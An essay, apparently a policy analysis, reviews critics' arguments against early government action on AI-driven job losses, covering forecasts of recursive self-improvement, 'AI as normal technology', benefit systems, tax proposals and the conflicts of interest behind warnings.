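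His forecast about jobs also shows the risk of acting early. Ten years later, American unemployment is 4 per cent. If the country had introduced a permanent basic income in 2016 because of such forecasts, it would have paid benefits for a decade in response to mass displacement that hadn't happened. Repairing the unemployment insurance system would have been a much better choice, because the pandemic overwhelmed that system in 2020.

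In 2015, Ng saw no realistic path from existing software to a dangerous machine, and thought human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms". AI companies now use AI for much of their research and have announced plans to automate it. The policy writer Dean Ball argues in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) that people should now debate how this automation will happen and what it will mean, rather than whether it will happen.

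Ball himself considers a wide range of outcomes. Anthropic's chief executive has estimated that human researchers improve algorithmic efficiency by about 400 per cent a year. If gains were proportional to the number of automated researchers, ten times as many researchers would raise that rate to 4,000 per cent, but Ball thinks this unlikely. Automation might only double the rate, or raise it by a fifth to 480 per cent. In the worst case, automated researchers would find the same improvements sooner and then have no more to find.

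Ball also warns that outsiders may not notice the change, just as a person by the road can hardly tell a car going 200 miles an hour from one going 300. Officials could then miss the earliest warning unless AI companies reported it.

The objection that recursive self-improvement is too remote disputes the first premise, that it has a real chance of arriving within the period for which governments plan. METR's measurements and the companies' own plans make a delay of centuries very hard to defend, but they don't show how large the economic effects would be.

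### AI as normal technology

A stronger case for waiting holds regardless of when AI can improve itself. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make it in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to have profound effects, but over decades.

Some who argue for waiting distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing products, deciding to use those products, and spreading them through society. Recursive self-improvement would directly speed up only the invention of methods.

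Electricity is their main historical example. Nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electrification had barely affected productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, which also required different hiring, training and ways of organising work.

Learning from the real world can be slow too. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to beat people at chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving, which provided better data. But this took more than two decades because each round had to be safe on real roads.

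Tests before release can miss serious faults. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which meant the doctor already suspected an infection.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think figures on AI use exaggerate its spread. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

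*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) applies the argument to recursive self-improvement. An AI system can improve its own design, but doing so does not remove obstacles in the outside world. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* lists some of them, including court cases, legal compliance, old computer systems and political opposition.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the well-known rapid-progress scenario AI 2027, takes the opposing view in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group expects recursive self-improvement to begin within two to ten years and to produce models so capable that present limits no longer matter.

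This could happen if AI learned to fit into firms as they are. Factories had to change to suit electric motors because the motors could not adapt. An AI system that learned like a capable new employee could use a firm's old software and ask colleagues about anything nobody had written down. Some things would still cause delays, such as laws that require a doctor's signature.

In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the two groups agree that "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do almost everything people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply, would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it within the next decade. They disagree more about how it could be built. Narayanan and Kapoor think that developing it would itself require slow learning from the real world, while the AI 2027 group thinks automated research could get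 there quickly.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that it is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. In 2025 they thought AI researchers were nowhere close to it. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, which makes that judgement less secure but does not contradict their argument about slow adoption.

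If they are right, warning time will be much longer than lead time, and the second premise fails. Adoption so far supports their view, but it involves systems that still need a lot of help to fit into a workplace. A planner who is 80 per cent sure they are right must still allow for a 20 per cent chance of faster change.

### Resilience without forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to planning based on the odds of an AI catastrophe. An insurer can count past car accidents, and a poker player can calculate the chance of a good hand. Nobody has comparable records or exact models for advanced AI, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by a factor of ten or more. The rule that weighs the expected loss from being late against the cost of preparing is of little use if planners cannot tell whether the probability is 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent.

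They recommend resilience instead, which means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage from whatever happens. Many of their proposals are "no regret" policies that would help in any future, such as more technical expertise in government and early warning systems. They also support stronger safety nets and compensation for people who lose out from automation.

Some measures are worthwhile even if there is no chance that AI will have large effects. For example, a government should build a better payment system if it would save 1.2 times its cost in ordinary recessions. An office to collect a special AI tax would be useless without large effects from AI, so the case for it depends entirely on how likely they are. The objection to forecasts is therefore a strong argument against the tax office, but it doesn't weaken the case for the payment system.

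General resilience might not be enough, however. Unemployment insurance would help little if pay for office work fell permanently, and preparing for that requires thinking about AI in particular. Drafting a law takes so little effort that a government needs only a rough idea of the odds to justify it.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan explain why governments neglect resilience. Building it requires legislators, agencies and many other bodies to work together, and the American system gives too many of them the power to block a decision. They mainly discuss cyberattacks and biological weapons, but the same obstacles delay reforms to benefits. If they are right about how badly government works, such reforms will take a long time, which is a reason to start early.

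### Too little is known to design anything

In *Betting on Humans*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that nobody can know what AI will do to work, including which industries, age groups and levels of seniority it will affect, and how quickly. They add that the end of most human work would at first look much like an ordinary industrial revolution, because both would begin with some people losing their jobs.

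No one can tell who will earn the profits, either. Suppose a government buys shares in AI companies to pay for future benefits, and competition then drives the price of AI down to its cost. Most of the profits would go to chipmakers or to firms that use AI, and the government's shares would earn very little just as more people claimed benefits.

Leicht and Ball oppose a token tax because the heaviest users of AI may not be the firms that profit from it or replace workers with it. For example, an old firm might use a great deal of AI to help its staff compete with leaner rivals. Leicht and Ball prefer to raise the corporate income tax, which would collect money from whichever companies made the profits.

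The economics writer Noah Smith had a related complaint about "We Must Act Now", the public appeal of July 2026. In *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, he objected that it named no policies and that, if the organisers later proposed some, people would assume he supported them. He compared the appeal to a fallacy in which a politician reasons that "we must do something", that a certain plan is something, and that we must therefore do it.

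Smith's criticism of the statement is fair, but it does not apply to a proposal that specifies an indicator, a threshold and a payment. He says he would consider signing a more specific one. He also suspects that the best economic policy may be to do nothing, because AI has harmed jobs much less than many people in the industry predicted.

Not knowing which jobs will disappear is a good reason to choose measures that work for any job. Unemployment insurance covers a laid-off accountant and a laid-off driver under the same rules. Leicht and Ball reach a similar conclusion and support faster economic statistics, training with local employers who have vacancies, and policies that are ready "on the shelf".

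One policy they would prepare in advance is a subsidy for junior jobs. In the simplest version, an employer could deduct half of a new worker's wage from its taxable income in the first year, and ten percentage points less each year after that. If this came on top of the ordinary deduction for wages, an employer paying tax at 21 per cent would save $6,300 in the first year on a $60,000 job. That might persuade an employer who was undecided about hiring, but it would not protect a job that AI could do for a tenth of the salary.

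Leicht and Ball want a subsidy to keep firms looking for useful work for beginners while those firms reorganise around AI. They admit that employers could exploit it, and would introduce it only once better statistics made abuse easier to detect.

Uncertainty about design challenges the fourth premise, that governments can choose useful measures now. Small improvements to existing programmes are the easiest measures to justify, but it may be hard to win public support for them. Leicht and Ball think frightened voters will not be satisfied with such improvements and may turn to populists with bolder plans.

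### Steering and the damage from acting early

John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, thinks early action could do harm. On the Cato Institute's podcast *AI Must We Act Now* (2026), he argues that governments usually "steer" a technology by slowing it down to protect somebody. He blames vague fears for holding back nuclear power for a generation and keeping genetically modified crops out of Europe. Axios quotes him as saying that "preemptive dirigisme", or state direction in advance, is killing European technology.

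Cochrane expects AI to create more jobs than it destroys, as earlier technologies did. When automated looms spread in Britain in the early 1800s, skilled weavers lost income, but cloth became so cheap that sales soared and the industry employed far more people. He would deal with problems as they appear. He says anyone who wants to regulate sooner should first identify a market failure, meaning something markets handle badly on their own.

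Smith doubts that governments could steer AI to help workers, because inventors cannot predict how businesses will use a general-purpose technology. For example, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to replace radiologists within a few years, but their hiring and pay rose.

Daron Acemoglu, the best-known supporter of steering, answers that AI already has a direction. According to Axios, he regards the industry's pursuit of human-level AI as an agenda for displacing people from meaningful work. If he is right, leaving companies alone favors that agenda. But officials who wanted to change the direction would still have to know which tools would help workers, and Acemoglu does not explain in his reply how they could know this.

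Some tax changes would require much less foresight. Leicht and Ball point out that American taxes and overheads make employing people expensive, while the tax system favours investment in AI. A government can correct this imbalance without predicting what any particular AI system will do.

Andrew McAfee, who has worked with Erik Brynjolfsson on technology and the economy for 15 years, also refused to sign the statement. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* (2026), he objects to the statement's "upstream governance", or setting up rules and institutions before anyone knows what AI's effects will be. His rewrite of the statement leaves out steering and calls for "the capabilities needed to respond quickly and effectively".

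Suppose an insurer wants to automate its claims department. Under upstream governance, it might first need a regulator's permission, which could delay the change even if nobody would have lost a job. Under McAfee's approach, the insurer could go ahead, and if it dismissed any clerks, the state would be ready to pay them within two weeks. Somebody would have to build the payment system before the clerks needed it, so McAfee's approach is also a form of early preparation.

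*A Call For Action on AI Raises More Questions* uses Europe's main data-protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as an example of a rule that went wrong. The EU adopted it in 2016 to protect consumers, but the essay says it increased large companies' share of the market. This is plausible because the cost of following a law often takes up a larger share of a small firm's revenue. A $1 million legal bill is a tenth of revenue for a firm with $10 million in sales, but only a ten-thousandth for one with $10 billion.

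The essay cites no evidence, but research supports part of the claim. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) examined the outside companies that provide services such as advertising to more than 27,000 websites. In the week after the law took effect in 2018, websites used 15 per cent fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. Concentration among the suppliers rose by 17 per cent, largely because Google and Facebook gained market share.

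Both overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, although the effect lasted among advertising suppliers. The study covers one industry over a few months, so it does not settle how the law affected competition in general.

The data-protection law is a good reason to be wary of rules that impose costs on every company, but it has little relevance to better statistics or faster benefit payments. Some policies meant to protect workers could still do similar damage. Leicht and Ball cite research, most notably by the economist Philippe Aghion, which found that strict limits on dismissals discourage innovation and make it harder for new firms to enter a market.

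These criticisms concern the third premise, that acting too late costs more than acting too early. The cost of acting early includes government spending and any growth that a policy prevents. In a $30 trillion economy, a rule that reduced annual growth by a tenth of a percentage point would cost about $30 billion in its first year. That loss could easily outweigh the rule's benefits, whereas a new survey of employers would hardly affect growth.

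Cochrane's approach of waiting for problems to appear would work well for raising existing benefits, as in 2020, but much less well for anything that takes years to build.

### Who gains from the warning

AI companies may benefit from predictions of upheaval. A product that could replace millions of office workers sounds valuable to investors, and a company that warns about the danger may gain influence over the rules. Several people from AI companies signed the July statement, and one of them helped organise it. The economist Brad DeLong, who republished Smith's essay, likened the statement to a "marketing funnel" for one faction's agenda.

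Researchers have interests as well. Cochrane thought the appeal sounded like a request for research funding, because it came from a Stanford laboratory that studies the digital economy. Critics also have interests. McAfee, for instance, co-founded a company that helps organisations understand how AI is changing them.

A warning from someone with a motive to exaggerate is weaker evidence, but it may still be true. Suppose someone puts the chance of large job losses at 10 per cent, and an AI company then warns of them. If the company had a 90 per cent chance of issuing that warning were the danger real, and a 60 per cent chance were it not, the estimate should rise only to about 14 per cent. Suppose instead that the warning came from an independent expert, who had a 60 per cent chance of giving it were the danger real and a 10 per cent chance were it not. The estimate should then rise from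 10 to 40 per cent.

Acemoglu is closer to the independent expert, since he has long doubted that AI will do much for productivity. Guggenheim (2026) reports in *AI's Economic Reckoning* that Acemoglu thinks AI is likely to displace 10 per cent of jobs within the next decade. Other economists are less worried. A month before the statement, the Wall Street Journal asked 16 leading economists about AI's net effect on the number of jobs. Platformer reports that eight expected no change, five expected losses and three expected gains.

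Companies can also have reasons to play down the danger, because predictions of mass unemployment may lead to new taxes or limits on data centres. So it is hard to tell which way their interests bias their statements about jobs.

The conflict of interest matters most for the first premise. Much of the evidence on how close AI is to improving itself comes from AI companies, and even METR's assessment relied on data that Anthropic provided and partly redacted. The companies had no part in the evidence for the second and third premises, which includes the slow start of unemployment insurance in the 1930s and the lasting losses of displaced workers.

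Leicht and Ball call AI developers "untrustworthy narrators" on jobs, because their revenue depends on selling AI for office work. Yet only the developers have detailed records of how customers use their models. Leicht and Ball conclude that the companies should share these data with well-staffed government agencies. Distrust of the companies is therefore a reason to begin independent measurement of AI's effects soon.

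### What the critics would accept

Most of these critics accept some early preparation. In Asterisk's joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the AI 2027 group that governments should build the expertise to track AI's capabilities and spread. They agree on this policy without having settled their disagreement about how fast AI will advance. The AI 2027 group expected strong AGI between 2030 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor thought people would still do many jobs better than AI fifty years from now.

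Two writers reject the July appeal altogether. The economist Arnold Kling says in *Economics Links, 7/19/2026* that any libertarian could see that the effort would end badly. Mani Basharzad of the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British think tank, argues in FEE's *We Need to Do Nothing About AI* (2026) that governments should do nothing until they have clear evidence of widespread economic harm.

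The table compares the views of the critics who explain their positions most fully.

| Critic | Steering AI | Better measurement | Capacity to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Oppose limiting who can build powerful AI | Support it | Support it |
| Leicht and Ball | Oppose freezing jobs in place, but favour some tax changes | Support it | Support it |
| McAfee | Opposes it | Supports more research | Supports it |
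| Smith | Opposes it | Takes no clear position | Wants to see specific proposals |
| Cochrane | Opposes it | Sees no need for a special research effort | Would respond once problems appear |
| Basharzad | Opposes it | Would do nothing yet | Would do nothing yet |

Cochrane doubts the value of more research because economists already write many papers about AI and nobody can know the effects of a completely new technology in advance. This is a reasonable objection to more forecasts, but a weaker one to better statistics, which record what has already happened.

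His demand for a market failure can also be met. Good public statistics help everyone, including people who do not pay for them, so private firms have too little reason to produce them. Private companies struggle to sell unemployment insurance because the people most likely to lose their jobs are the most eager to buy it, and because a recession brings many claims at once. Both are standard reasons for a government to act, and they apply even without AI.

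Basharzad says that if AI were transforming the economy, its effects should already be visible in jobs and productivity figures. But the July statement is about the next ten years, and even the extreme scenario for 2030 looks much like the others until 2028. Basharzad's other arguments are mostly about regulation, which he fears would protect established firms and discourage new ones. Those arguments are no particular reason to keep running a benefits system on software from the 1960s.

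Waiting for widespread harm also means starting late on anything slow to build. Basharzad could accept this delay if he thought markets would quickly provide new work for people who lose their jobs, or that any system built early would do more harm than good. Research on displaced workers is strong evidence against the first belief. The second is a judgement about government, so better forecasts of AI would not change it.

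Even people who distrust government have a reason to want some preparation, because politicians will probably act in a crisis. Leicht and Ball expect them to use whatever ideas are available. The flat $600 supplement of 2020 shows how crude a hurried policy can be when nobody has prepared a better one.
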